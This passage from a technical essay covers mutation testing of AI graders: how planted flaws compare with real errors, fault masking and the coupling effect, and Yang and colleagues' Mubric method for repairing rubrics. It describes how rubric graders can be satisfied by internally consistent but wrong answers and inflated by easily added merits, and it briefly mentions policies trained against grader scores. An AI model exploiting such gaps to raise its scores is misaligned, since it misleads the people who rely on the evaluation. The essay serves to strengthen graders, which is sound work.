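Better operators could cover the 32 faults in the first two rows. One of these faults was a call that left out an argument, `solve(min, max)` where the programmer needed `solve(f, min, max)`. The researchers saw no obvious operator for the other 63, which were 17 percent of all faults.

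Some of the 63 look like tiny mistakes. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking `u * v == 0`. In Java's 32-bit arithmetic, 65,536 × 65,536 overflows and gives 0, so the check can succeed when neither number is zero. The correct version tests each number separately. An ordinary mutation of that version, such as changing a 0 to a 1, fails on everyday inputs, so catching it doesn't require testing very large numbers.

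The 37 wrong algorithms are the most relevant to graders because they most closely resemble answers that take a mistaken approach. They make up only a tenth of the sample, but the sample favors small mistakes. Every fault came from a program with a thorough test suite, and the researchers kept only faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. Developers would normally have noticed a grossly wrong program long before it could enter such a collection.

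### Mutants written by language models

A language model can write mutants without fixed operators, so its mutants might resemble real bugs more closely. *On the Use of Large Language Models in Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 851 real Java bugs. Of these, 605 came from Defects4J, a standard collection that includes Just's 357 faults. The other 246 came from programming contests held in 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them.

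Each method planted mutants in the corrected code at the place where the bug had been. A method detected a bug if the tests that killed its mutants also exposed the bug.

| Source of the mutants | Mutants | All 851 bugs detected | 246 newer bugs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 539,715 | 93.4% | 84.6% |
| Major (fixed rules) | 346,282 | 74.4% | 56.1% |
| PIT (fixed rules) | 2,890,433 | 51.3% | 49.2% |
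| StarChat (smaller open model) | 463,248 | 47.1% | 32.9% |

GPT-4o's lead over Major was larger on the newer bugs (28 points) than overall (19 points), so memorization does not explain it. The number of mutants does not explain it either, since PIT made five times as many as GPT-4o and detected far fewer bugs. But the advantage depends on the model, because StarChat did worse than both rule-based tools. About a quarter of GPT-4o's mutants were wasted because they did not compile, compared with fewer than 2 percent of Major's.

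The design gave every method the bug's location, which a tester would not have. The results show which kinds of change behave most like the real bug once its location is known, an easier problem than finding the bug. The methods also differed less per mutant than the totals suggest. For 43.6 percent of GPT-4o's mutants and 36.0 percent of Major's, at least one test that exposed the bug also killed the mutant.

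In the more recent *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can plant faults that a particular test suite misses. They gave models short Python problems, each with a correct solution and a few tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests. They then used a much larger hidden test suite to check that the bug was real. On the two benchmarks, 87.7 and 79.1 percent of attempts produced a real fault that passed the visible tests. When the same models couldn't see the tests, the figures were 12.2 and 23.0 percent, and for a rule-based tool they were 4.4 and 5.7 percent.

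The same method could quickly expose gaps in a rubric if a model read the rubric and tried to write a bad response that satisfied it. Such faults show what a grader can miss, but not how often a policy would make them by accident, so a score computed from them would be a poor guide to the grader's usual error rate.

Language models in both studies still made small edits. Wang, Chen and colleagues' prompt limited each mutation to one line, and Kiele and colleagues told the model not to rewrite the function completely. The models produced more varied and realistic mistakes than fixed rules did, but the instructions ruled out solutions that were wrong from the beginning.

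### When the whole answer is wrong

For language models, the corresponding hypothesis would be that a wrong response is a few small edits away from a good one. Some are, such as an otherwise sound explanation with one wrong figure, one reversed comparison or one step that does not follow. Others can't be fixed with small edits, because the model took a mistaken approach, invented its sources or answered a different question.

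The task from Yang and colleagues' appendix, estimating how many words people speak on Earth each day, can show the difference. The reference response multiplies the number of people by speaking time and speed and gets about 47 trillion. Suppose that a simpler rubric than theirs awards one point for each of these items:

1. The response states its assumptions.
2. The arithmetic is correct.
3. The total follows from the assumptions.
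4. The response explains each step.

An experimenter edits the reference in four ways: changing a figure in the middle of the calculation, deleting an assumption, altering the total and removing an explanation. The grader deducts a point on at least one item for each edit. If any deduction counts as a catch, the mutation score is 100 percent.

Suppose a model answers, "I assume that an adult knows about 20,000 words and that there are 8 billion people. Multiplying the two gives 160 trillion, so people speak about 160 trillion words a day." The method is nonsense, because the number of words a person knows is not the number they speak in a day. Yet the response states its assumptions, multiplies correctly, bases its total on them and explains its step, so a judge that applies the four items as written gives it full marks. Checking the total might not catch the error either, since 160 trillion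 is only about 3.4 times the reference's figure, and a grader may allow a rough estimate that much error.

Another response might assume 7,000 languages with 20,000 words each and arrive at 140 million. That is an estimate of how many different words exist, which is a different question, and it is more than 300,000 times too small. The response still earns full marks under the same four items.

No single edit to the reference produces either of the two wholly wrong responses, because an edit changes only one part and keeps the reference's method. The edited answer also often contradicts itself. When the experimenter changes 7,800 to 78,000 but keeps the total, a judge can find the flaw by comparing neighboring sentences, without knowing anything about speech. Both wholly wrong responses are internally consistent, so a judge has to assess whether the method suits the question.

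A better operator would change an early assumption and recalculate everything that depends on it. With 13 words a minute instead of 130, the total becomes 4.7 trillion and the steps are still consistent with each other. Such a flaw tests whether the grader checks assumptions against real-world facts, and it resembles the consistent but wrong output files in Li, Shi and colleagues' harder suite. However, the altered answer still uses a sound method.

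Planted edits can only partly test whether a grader catches invented sources. An experimenter can replace one real citation with an invented one and check whether the grader catches it. A grader that looks up every source should catch both this edit and a response whose sources are all invented. One that looks for inconsistencies instead may catch a single invented study that conflicts with the others but accept five invented studies that agree.

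Edits to a single reference also miss some ordinary slips. In the elimination argument, the mutants are variants of the program that the programmer actually wrote. A grader's mutants are variants of the reference response, but the policy may write a slightly wrong version of a different good response. For example, boiling can be explained equally well in terms of steam bubbles or vapor pressure. If the reference uses vapor pressure, editing it would never produce a steam-bubble explanation with one wrong word, which a model could write. Using several references that take different approaches would fix this, but it would not help with responses whose approach is mistaken.

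The gap between real and planted errors matters less for some graders. A verifier that compares a final number with the known answer rejects every response with the wrong number, however the model arrived at it. A wrong algorithm often fails many ordinary tests, so a code verifier may catch it more easily than a subtle slip. The gap matters most for rubric graders whose items describe the parts of a good answer without checking whether the approach is right.

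Experimenters can allow for the gap by estimating how common each type of error is. If a share *s* of a model's wrong responses are near misses, and the grader catches a share *M* of near misses and a share *w* of the others, it catches

$$R = sM + (1-s)w$$

of all wrong responses. Suppose the mutation score is 90 percent and 70 percent of the errors are near misses. If real near misses are as easy to catch as planted ones, *R* lies between 63 percent (*w* = 0) and 93 percent (*w* = 1). Planting more edits would narrow the uncertainty about *M* but would not narrow this range.

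To estimate *s*, an experimenter could sample wrong responses and ask people to correct each with as few changes as possible, much as Gopinath and colleagues measured bug fixes. The share probably varies with the task. A model should make mostly slips on the types of question it usually answers correctly, but on questions beyond its ability it has no sound approach to slip from. The programmers in the software studies had also tested their code and fixed obvious failures before anyone counted the remaining bugs. A model that runs its code or checks its sources before answering does some of the same checking, but a grader also has to score unchecked answers. All of this concerns ordinary mistakes, not those of a policy trained against the grader's scores.

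### Drawing flaws from observed errors

Experimenters can base planted flaws on real errors. Yang and colleagues derive some of their operators from errors in real responses, and software researchers have similarly used past bug fixes. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) took a program that repairs bugs from templates and used it to plant bugs. The planted bugs had 14 percent more links to real faults than PIT's and 3 percent more than Major's.

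The method in Wang, Deng and colleagues' later study relies more heavily on past bugs. For each piece of code to be mutated, it searches 130,000 real bugs and their fixes for similar code, and a language model uses the matches as examples. In one case the search returned the fix for a bug in which a programmer had confused the rows and columns of a chart. The model then changed a call that counted a table's rows to count its columns. The researchers also trained models on 13,760 earlier mutants that had behaved like real bugs, all from projects outside the evaluation.

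This method detected 92.6 percent of 1,991 Java bugs, compared with 57.9 percent for the earlier method by Wang, Chen and colleagues. The earlier method had reached 93.4 percent with GPT-4o, but the newer study mainly used smaller open models, so the improvement shows how much real examples help a weaker model. It also shows that errors observed in some projects can help find errors in others.

Modeling planted flaws on observed errors is the best answer to the charge that they are unrealistic, but it covers only the kinds of error that somebody has already seen. The collection of 130,000 example bugs, for instance, includes only bugs that were fixed in a single place in the code. Patterns also differ between settings. Gopinath and colleagues found that replacing one variable with another made up 18 percent of single-place fixes in Java and 9 percent in Haskell. Likewise, a list of errors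 from one model's medical answers may be a poor match for the errors in another model's answers, or in the same model's legal answers.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much a collection of wrong responses leaves out. If an experimenter sorts *n* wrong responses into kinds, and *n*₁ kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next wrong response is of a new kind is about *n*₁/*n*. With 14 kinds seen once, the estimate is 7 percent for 200 responses and 28 percent for 50. It depends on how finely the experimenter divides the kinds, and it assumes that the next response comes from the same model and mixture of tasks.

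It also assumes that someone recognized the wrong responses as wrong. If the experimenter collects responses that the current grader rejected, they will contain only errors that this grader already catches, and a mutation score based on them will be too high. People or an independent check must find the errors, including those in responses that the grader accepted.

Experimenters can also use observed errors to generate responses that are wrong throughout, rather than editing the reference. They can tell a language model to answer a new question from scratch while repeating a mistake seen elsewhere, such as confusing how many words people know with how many they speak. But a character-by-character comparison can't confirm that the mistake is there, and the model may produce a sound answer by accident. Someone therefore has to judge each response as a whole, which planting a known flaw was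 meant to avoid.

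## Whether simple flaws stand in for complex ones

Mutation testing plants one change in each copy of a program, but real programs and responses can have several faults at once. Planting every combination would be impractical. FIND, a Fortran program of only 28 lines, has 528,906 possible mutants with two changes. Testers therefore rely on the coupling effect, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) introduced as the observation that, in many cases, tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones. If the same holds for graders, an experimenter can plant single flaws and trust the result for responses that contain several.

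### What the coupling effect claims

A. Jefferson Offutt made the observation testable in *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect* (1992). He called a fault simple if a single change to one statement can repair it, and complex otherwise. In 2017, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, built on his distinction between two versions of the claim:

- The mutation coupling effect: tests that kill all mutants with one change also kill a large share of the mutants with several changes.
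- The general coupling effect: tests that detect all simple faults also detect a large share of complex faults.

Neither version covers whether mutants predict real bugs, a separate question that Just tested on 357 Java faults. The term "fault coupling" can also mislead, because Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) use it for the opposite situation, in which tests detect faults in isolation but miss them in combination. They proved that this does not happen for some important classes of fault in conditions built from a restricted set of logical operators.

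It does happen elsewhere. Suppose a ticket office admits people aged 18 or older and records ages with decimals. Its program has two faults, a limit of 17 instead of 18 and the sign `>` instead of `>=`.

| Condition | Age 17 | Age 17.5 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age >= 18` (correct) | refuse | refuse | admit |
| `age >= 17` (wrong limit) | admit | admit | admit |
| `age > 18` (wrong sign) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
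| `age > 17` (both faults) | refuse | admit | admit |

If a program should admit people aged 18 or over (`age >= 18`), a test at 17 kills the mutant with the wrong limit (`age >= 17`), and a test at 18 kills the mutant with the wrong operator (`age > 18`). A program with both faults (`age > 17`) passes both tests, because at each of these ages one fault cancels the other, but it wrongly admits everyone between 17 and 18. Software researchers call this fault masking.

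### How often faults mask each other in programs

Offutt's experiment suggests that masking is very rare among mutants. According to *A Mutation Testing Tool for Java Programs* (Bybro, 2003), Offutt generated 951 mutants with one change each from a small program that classifies triangles, then built a test set that killed them all. He ran the same tests on 350,982 mutants with two changes, and only ten survived, about one in 35,000.

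Bybro warns that this result doesn't prove the general version, because nobody knows whether mutants with two changes resemble complex real faults. It shows only that faults that tests catch separately seldom cancel out when combined. The result also comes from a test set that kills every single-change mutant, and few teams have such a test set.

Gopinath and colleagues note that the coupling effect, as usually stated, does not apply to weaker test suites because it assumes that the tests detect every simple fault. They replace it with the composite fault hypothesis, which is about individual tests. Under this hypothesis, a test that detects a fault in isolation will, with high probability κ, still detect it when other faults are present.

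The researchers estimated κ using 25 Java libraries from the Apache Commons project. In each library, they undid past code changes one at a time and kept the reversals that made a test fail, which gave them faults in places developers had changed. They then combined random pairs of faults from the same library, producing 1,126 usable pairs. The estimated κ was 0.999, so nearly every test that failed for one of the faults alone also failed when both were present.

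In the largest library, which is for mathematics, up to 64 faults were combined at once. The table gives averages per combination and percentages calculated from those averages.

| Faults combined | Tests that fail for the separate faults | No longer fail for the combination | Newly fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.67 | 0.03 (0.4%) | 0.00 |
| 8 | 30.53 | 0.17 (0.6%) | 0.06 |
| 32 | 109.85 | 1.37 (1.2%) | 0.48 |
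| 64 | 220.25 | 3.00 (1.4%) | 2.25 |

Masking stays rare, but its share more than triples between 2 faults and 64.

These figures are probably more favorable than they would be for faults that sit close together. Two random faults in a large library usually affect unrelated code, so neither can mask the other. The results were much worse for one smaller library, BeanUtils, where pairs of faults broke 4.8 tests on average when separate and only 1.6 when combined. BeanUtils had little influence on the estimate of κ because that estimate came from a line fitted to the number of failing tests, which gave the most weight to pairs that broke many tests.

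Other researchers have looked for exceptions. Yue Jia and Mark Harman's *Higher Order Mutation Testing* (2009) studied mutants with two or more changes, called higher-order mutants, and focused on those that are harder to kill than the single changes they contain, which it called subsuming. A subsuming mutant is strongly subsuming if every test that kills it also kills each of its changes separately. Of Gopinath and colleagues' 1,126 pairs, 56 were subsuming and 2 strongly subsuming. Strongly subsuming mutants are useful because one of them can replace several ordinary ones, and Diniz, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Do Mutations of Strongly Subsuming Second-Order Mutants Really Mask Each Other?*, count the search for them among the most promising ways to reduce the work of mutation testing.

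### Why the theory expects masking to be rare

K. S. How Tai Wah offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Study of Fault Coupling* (2000), and Gopinath and colleagues simplified and extended it. Both treat a program as a chain of functions, each passing its output to the next.

Take a program with two steps, *g* followed by *h*, and a fault in each. On some test input, the correct *g* produces the value *j*, and the correct *h* turns *j* into the right answer *k*. The faulty *g* instead produces a wrong value *j′*. The test misses the pair of faults only if the faulty *h* happens to turn *j′* into *k*. Suppose *h* accepts *m* possible inputs and can give *n* possible outputs. There are then *n*ᵐ functions that could take its place, and *n*ᵐ⁻¹ of them turn *j′* into *k*. If all are equally likely, the test still detects the pair with probability

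$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{n^{m-1}}{n^m} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

The chance of masking is one in a million for a step that produces an amount between 0 and 999,999 cents, but one in two for a step that answers yes or no. The ticket office program answers yes or no, so the theory gives little assurance that masking will be rare in it.

Wah's version of the result assumes that each function's inputs and outputs come from the same set, that different inputs give different outputs (with some exceptions), and that the chain has far fewer functions than there are possible values. Wah predicts that coupling weakens as the chain gets longer. Gopinath and colleagues drop these assumptions and conclude that the rate of masking stays at 1/*n* however many faults there are. They still assume that every function gives an output for every input, that the sets of inputs and outputs are finite, and that a fault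 does not change the type of a function's output.

Both versions treat all faulty functions as equally likely, which is unrealistic because programmers are more likely to write a sorting program that is slightly wrong than one that shuffles its list. Gopinath and colleagues argue that faults close to the correct code should mask each other even less often, but they admit that this needs evidence.

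The remaining assumption is that the two faults can be separated, with one in *g* and the other in *h*. Gopinath and colleagues show that some cannot. For example, a function that swaps two values contains the line `x, y = y, x`. Changing the first variable on the right gives `x, y = x, x`, which copies *x* into both places. Changing the second gives `x, y = y, y`, which copies *y* into both. Making both changes gives `x, y = x, y`, which does nothing. Running the two single faults one after the other would not predict this behavior. Gopinath and colleagues call this strong interaction and treat the result as a new fault. The theory leaves open whether tests that catch each single fault will also catch the combined fault.

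### The same assumptions for a rubric grader

A rubric grader adds up item scores instead of passing one function's output to the next, so no item can correct another item's wrong score. This rules out masking for many flaws. If adding a flaw to a response never raises its score on any item, two flaws together lower the total score and every item score by at least as much as either flaw alone. A grader that catches one of them under a total-drop or item-drop rule therefore also catches the pair, and apart from noise, the coupling effect would hold exactly.

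The condition fails when an item judges how parts of a response fit together. A response loses a point for consistency if one statement is changed to contradict the previous one, but changing the previous statement to match can restore the point, so the two flaws are not separable in the theory's terms. Such dependence is limited to certain lines of a program, but it occurs throughout most reasoning, where each conclusion relies on earlier ones.

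Pairs of flaws are also not equally likely, and this makes missed pairs more common. Offutt's tests missed one in 35,000 arbitrary pairs. But a model that adopts a wrong figure early in a calculation normally goes on to use it, so the later figures change in the way that keeps the response consistent.

A rubric item also has few possible outputs. An item scored yes or no has two, and an item scored from 0 to 4 has five. Taken at face value, the formula would put the chance of masking at 50 percent for the first and 20 percent for the second. Gopinath and colleagues cite studies suggesting that software functions with many possible inputs and few possible outputs tend to mask faults. A rubric item is an extreme case, because it reduces a page of text to one of a few numbers.

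Wah also found that trimming a test set to the minimum makes masking more dangerous, and that having several tests detect each fault is safer. The same should apply to rubric items.

### Three wrong figures that agree

The word-count estimate in Yang and colleagues' appendix has two lines of arithmetic, one for the words a person speaks in a day and one for the world's total. Suppose a rubric item requires each result to follow from the figures before it, and an experimenter multiplies some of the figures by ten.

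| Figures changed | First line | Second line | Consistency item |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 130 × 60 = 7,800 | 6 billion × 7,800 = 46.8 trillion | satisfied |
| speaking speed | 1,300 × 60 = 7,800 (false) | 6 billion × 7,800 = 46.8 trillion | fails |
| words per person | 130 × 60 = 78,000 (false) | 6 billion × 78,000 = 46.8 trillion (false) | fails |
| total | 130 × 60 = 7,800 | 6 billion × 7,800 = 468 trillion (false) | fails |
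| all three | 1,300 × 60 = 78,000 | 6 billion × 78,000 = 468 trillion | satisfied |

Changing any two of the figures also leaves at least one line false, so an experimenter who tried each change alone and every pair would find that the item catches all six. It misses the seventh combination, in which all three figures change, both lines of arithmetic are correct, and the answer is ten times too large. The only flaw left is the premise, because nobody speaks 1,300 words a minute, which is more than 21 words a second.

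Testing random combinations of changes would be a slow way to find such cases. Only one of the seven combinations masks the flaw here, and the proportion shrinks as the calculation gets longer. A calculation with ten linked figures has 1,023 combinations, and only changing all ten figures keeps every line consistent. Yet a model that wrongly believed people speak 1,300 words a minute would write the response that masks the flaw here. It would have made one mistake, although its text would differ from the reference in three figures. Whether a flaw counts as simple therefore depends on whether the experimenter counts edits to the text or mistakes in the reasoning.

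The operator suggested earlier changes an assumption, recalculates everything after it, and treats all the resulting changes as one flaw. The experimenter can then see that the rubric needs another item, such as one requiring a realistic speaking speed of 100 to 200 words a minute. The speed item catches all four combinations that include the wrong speed, but it misses a wrong total on its own, so the rubric also needs the consistency item. Both items catch a wrong speed on its own, and the speed item still catches it when the other figures change to match. Wah recommended this kind of overlap as protection for test sets.

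### Single flaws that pass and combinations that fail

A grader with a pass mark can produce the opposite result. Suppose a rubric has ten items worth 10 points each, a response needs at least 75 points to pass, and the reference scores 100. Each of three planted flaws loses the points for one item.

| Flaws in the response | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| one | 90 | passes |
| two | 80 | passes |
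| three | 70 | fails |

None of the three flaws makes the response fail on its own, so the mutation score under the pass-mark rule is zero, even though the grader rejects a response that contains all three. A score based on single flaws can therefore be too low for a grader whose policy writes responses with many flaws. This does not contradict the coupling effect, which concerns simple faults that the tests do catch. In software, faults are much less often caught only in combination. In Gopinath and colleagues' 1,126 pairs of faults, combining the two made an average of only 0.04 additional tests fail.

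Recording the drop in points solves most of the problem, because an experimenter can add the drops and predict that three flaws will bring the score to 70. The prediction holds only if the flaws affect different items. Three arithmetic errors under one item may lower the score no more than one does, since an item's score can't go below zero.

More seriously, the addition shows that the pass mark allows any two of these flaws. A response that omits a unit, rounds a figure carelessly and skips an explanation would fail, while one whose only flaw is dangerous advice would pass with 90. If one flaw should be enough to fail a response, the rubric needs an item that the response must satisfy to pass, whatever its total score.

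### Flaws offset by added merits

A test suite rejects a program if any test fails, no matter how many others pass. Rubrics are usually less strict, and in one that adds points, passing other criteria can make up for failing one.

The repaired rubric for the boiling-water question gives one point each for the lower air pressure, the correct condition for boiling and a boiling temperature at some altitude. A response that explains the physics correctly but gives no temperature earns two points. A response that gets the condition for boiling wrong but adds "about 90 °C at 3,000 meters" also earns two points, because the point for the temperature makes up for the one lost on the explanation.

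The usual procedure can't show whether an added merit offsets a flaw, because it plants flaws in a reference that already earns full marks, and no merit can raise that score. To test for offsetting, the experimenter has to start from a good but incomplete response, plant a flaw and add a merit that the rubric rewards. The false-accept risk is highest for merits that a policy can easily add to almost any response, such as an extra figure, a list of sources or a paragraph of caveats.

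### Flaws that appear only across a long response

Some flaws arise only from changes to more than one passage. Suppose a long answer about a medicine warns at the beginning and again at the end not to drink alcohol with it. Deleting either warning alone does little harm, so an experimenter would probably discard both mutated responses as equivalent to the original. Deleting both leaves the reader with no warning. The same thing can happen in a program with two checks against the same bad input, where a fault appears only if both are removed. A procedure that discards harmless changes before combining them would never produce this flaw.

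Contradictions between distant passages cause a different difficulty. An answer might assume 6 billion speakers in its second paragraph and 8 billion in its thirtieth. Both figures are defensible, so a grader that checks each paragraph for errors may find none. It can catch the contradiction only by comparing the two passages, so a grader that scores well on short responses could still fail on long ones. Experimenters can easily vary the distance by planting the same contradiction in adjacent paragraphs and then many pages apart.

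### What studies of graders have tested

The mutation studies of graders mostly plant one flaw at a time. Delcourt and colleagues made one change to each class diagram, and Abrich made one hand edit to each reference solution. The clearest example is *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which tested whether three LLM judges check the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. For each of 720 mathematical solutions, the researchers kept an unedited control and made four copies, each with a different type of error. All three judges graded all 3,600 versions.

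One type of error changed a number between 40 and 70 percent of the way through the solution. The new number was a near miss, such as the old one with two digits swapped, and the final answer stayed correct. Placing the error in the middle kept a judge from finding it by reading only the first or last step. All the edits follow fixed rules and use no language model. Like the single changes to the word count, a wrong number before a correct answer usually contradicts the steps around it, so a judge could pass this test and still accept a wrong premise that the solution uses consistently.

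Some studies combine errors. *ProJudge* (2025) used GPT-4o to plant several realistic mistakes in each correct solution, producing data to test and train models that judge solutions step by step. Such data can show how many errors a judge finds in a badly flawed solution. Measuring how the errors interact would also require copies of the same solution with each error on its own.

No study of graders appears to have compared scores for the same flaws alone and in combination. The closest related studies concern code, and neither measures a grader. *Why Stop at One Error?* (2025) tests language models as debuggers of data science programs, with separate tasks for programs with one bug and programs with several. For each bug, the model has to find the line that caused the error and the line where it appeared, and reproduce Python's error message. *Tricky²* (2026) is designed to study how bugs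 by people and by language models interact. It has a model add exactly one bug to programs that contain human bugs, while preserving the old ones.

### An experiment that would settle it

The comparison needs four versions of each response: the reference, a copy with flaw *a*, a copy with flaw *b*, and a copy with both. The experimenter grades every version under the same kill rule and the same number of runs, and records the drop in points, *D*, from the reference. The interaction between the flaws is

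$$I = D_{ab} - D_a - D_b.$$

If *I* is zero, the combined drop equals the sum of the single drops, so it can be predicted from the single flaws. If *I* is negative but the combined drop is at least as large as either single drop, the flaws overlap, for instance because both affect the same item. If the combined drop is smaller than one of the single drops, the other flaw has masked that one or raised the score.

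Because a judge's verdicts vary, its catch rate on pairs of flaws should be compared with its rates on single flaws. Suppose a grader catches each of two flaws alone 70 percent of the time. If the flaws gave it independent chances, it would catch the pair 1 − 0.3² = 91 percent of the time. A rate near 70 percent would mean that the second flaw adds nothing, and a rate well below 70 would be evidence of masking. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on a rate near 80 percent is about 6 points, small enough to distinguish these outcomes.

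The pairs should not be random, since random flaws rarely depend on each other. Four kinds would cover the cases above:

- unrelated flaws, in claims that do not depend on each other
- linked flaws, where *b* carries the error in *a* forward into a later figure or conclusion
- paired deletions, where either passage makes up for the loss of the other
- a flaw with an added merit, starting from a reference that does not already have full marks

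Unrelated flaws should behave as the coupling effect predicts. If they do not, every mutation score based on single flaws is in doubt, since the grader would be missing flaws simply because a response contains more of them. If only linked flaws mask one another, the problem is narrower, and the experimenter could address it by adding operators that carry a mistake through the rest of the response.

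The experiment would still use combinations that an experimenter invented. To test the combinations that models really produce, researchers could collect real responses that contain several flaws, have people repair all of them, and then put each flaw back on its own. This would work backward from real examples, as Gopinath and colleagues did when they undid real changes. If the grader catches each flaw on its own but accepts the original response, the flaws masked each other.

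## Repairing a grader from the flaws it missed

Mutation testing can also improve a test suite, because each faulty mutant that survives reveals a missing test. An experimenter can likewise use the flaws that a grader missed to reword a rubric or add a check to a verifier. However, the repaired grader may catch those flaws without getting better at catching others.

### Surviving mutants at Google and Meta

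Google uses mutation testing for this purpose without computing a mutation score. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues explain in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) that a score for about two billion lines of code would take too much computation and would not help programmers decide what to do. When a programmer submits a change for review, the system plants faults only in changed lines that the tests execute, at most one per line. It shows some of the surviving mutants as comments on the code. The programmer can write a test that kills the mutant or mark it as not useful, and a reviewer can insist on a test.

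At first, programmers classified 85 percent of these mutants as unproductive. Some were equivalent to the original, and others could be killed only by a test that nobody should write. For example, a mutant might change the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could detect this, but it would then fail whenever someone made a harmless change to the capacity. Google's engineers used the programmers' feedback to write rules that exclude such code, and the productive share rose from 15 to 89 percent. By then the system had created almost 17 million mutants and shown 2 million of them in reviews to more than 24,000 developers. A rubric revised to catch every surviving flaw could likewise fill up with items that hardly matter.

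*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a tool that plants faults matching a particular concern. Meta used it in late 2024 to guard against privacy faults. A language model reads a piece of code with its tests and plants a fault resembling an earlier privacy bug. If the existing tests miss the fault, the model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original. If it judges that they differ, it tries to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

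From 10,795 pieces of code, ACH produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed. It classified 4,660 of them as real faults and wrote 571 tests. Of these tests, 277 executed no new line of code, so a team looking only at coverage would have discarded them. Engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73 percent. They considered only 36 percent of the tests they rated for relevance possibly or definitely related to privacy, so many of the accepted tests were useful for other reasons, such as checking an unusual input. Meta has since used mutants to generate tests for risky code changes just before release. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports that automatic checks of the warnings from these tests cut human review work by 70 percent.

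Meta's engineers spent no time on equivalent mutants. The language model alone recognized only 47 percent of them, but the rest could not lead to a test, because no test can kill an equivalent mutant. Rubrics lack this protection. If a harmless change removes a phrase from the reference response, a new rubric item can require that phrase. The reference will keep full marks and the changed response will lose points, so the repair will seem to have worked. Checking that each planted flaw does harm is therefore more important when repairing a rubric than when repairing a test suite.

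### How Mubric revises a rubric

The most complete attempt to repair graders this way is Mubric, a method that Yang and colleagues built for rubrics. To create the mutation operators it starts from, they sampled 1,000 tasks from OpenRubrics, where every task has a preferred and a dispreferred response. A language model was told which response was preferred, compared the two, and listed the specific defects of the dispreferred one. The model then grouped these defects by the kind of change that would produce them, such as omitting something or breaking a chain of reasoning, and by the aspect of quality they damaged. This produced 201 operators, each with a condition for when it applies and an instruction for planting the flaw.

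For a new task, Mubric then goes through these steps:

1. The judge model writes a rubric from the task description alone, and another model writes a reference response.
2. A model selects the operators that fit the task and applies each one separately to the reference.
3. A model checks that each mutated response contains the intended flaw and is worse because of it. Mubric discards any that fail.
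4. The judge scores the reference and the mutated responses, and a flaw counts as caught at a drop of 8 points overall or 2 on an item.
5. A model revises the rubric to cover the missed flaws. It can reword an item, change a weight or add an item, and it has to write general requirements, not rules aimed at one mutated response.
6. The judge scores the same mutated responses with the revised rubric. Mubric keeps the revision only if it penalizes the flaws better than the old rubric did.

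In one task, a person had falafel but no tahini, a paste of ground sesame seeds, and wanted a tahini recipe. The reference response recommended toasting the seeds lightly, because burnt seeds can taste bitter. The planted flaw replaced this advice with a false claim that toasting prevents bitterness by removing the seeds' natural oils. Both versions scored 100 on the initial rubric, which had seven items covering things like the ingredients and the order of the steps.

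The revision added an item requiring the response to make no false or misleading claims about tahini's ingredients, preparation or culinary properties. The reference still scored 100, but the mutated response fell to 87.5. It received one point out of four on the new item, and that loss alone would have counted as a catch. It also lost a point on an item about ingredient quantities, which the revision had reworded because of a different flaw. The false claim about oil changed no quantity, so that point was probably lost to noise, or the error may have affected the judge's scoring of other items.

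In Yang and colleagues' other two examples, the revision made an existing requirement more explicit. In the first, the item asked for arithmetic without major errors, and the judge missed the false multiplication in the word-count estimate. The revised item required every intermediate calculation to be correct. The second was a programming task in which the code had to show a user's entries on a results page, and the planted flaw sent the user back to the empty form. The judge missed this flaw under an item that asked for code that "correctly passes the two inputs to a result page". The revised item required the results page to appear after the form was submitted, and the score fell from 100 to 88.46.

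Two of these three repairs, "makes no false claims" and "every intermediate calculation is correct", would suit almost any rubric, so an experimenter could add them without planting flaws. Yang and colleagues did not compare Mubric with a fixed list of such items, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires mutants.

### How much the mutants contributed

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on 703 tasks in science and mathematics, programming, instruction following and conversation. Each task had a preferred and a dispreferred response, and a rubric was correct if it gave the preferred one a higher score. They used two judge models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Mubric's rubrics were correct 57.27 percent of the time. The best of six other methods was MRRG, which combines criteria written from several evaluators' points of view. Its rubrics were correct 49.78 percent of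 the time.

More than half of this lead comes from one dataset, the 129 conversation tasks from RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtle differences and misleading presentation. Without them, the published results give a lead of 3.7 percentage points instead of 7.5. (The percentages also imply that about 25 of the 1,406 planned comparisons are missing for Mubric and about as many for MRRG, too few to reverse their order.)

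Yang and colleagues tested simpler versions of Mubric to isolate the effect of the mutants. They used only the Gemini model, so the full method's score for comparison is 51.78 percent, not 57.27 percent.

| Rubric | Correct, out of 703 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, no revision | 337 | 47.94% |
| One revision by a model that saw no mutants | 319 | 45.38% |
| Revision using operators invented for each task | 311 | 44.24% |
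| Full Mubric | 364 | 51.78% |

Revising against the mutants gained 27 tasks over the initial rubric. This is the best estimate of what the mutants contributed, and it is smaller than Mubric's lead over other methods suggests. With the Gemini model, MRRG got 319 tasks right, 18 fewer than Mubric's initial rubric. Yang and colleagues report significance tests against the other methods but not against the initial rubric. The 27 tasks are a net gain, since the revision will have corrected some verdicts and spoiled others. That gain would be significant at the 5 percent level only if the revision changed the outcome on fewer than about 190 tasks.

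The second row is evidence that revising rubrics with mutants works better than revising them without. The same model revised the same rubrics without seeing any missed flaws and made them slightly worse. But this version also had no retest to reject bad revisions, so part of Mubric's advantage over it may come from being able to keep the old rubric.

The third row is the most worrying for the method. When a model invented the operators for each task from the task description and the reference, the revised rubrics got 26 fewer tasks right than the unrevised ones. This version differed from full Mubric only in where its operators came from, so its revisions presumably passed the same retest. They penalized the planted flaws better but did worse on real pairs of responses.

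### What 57 percent means

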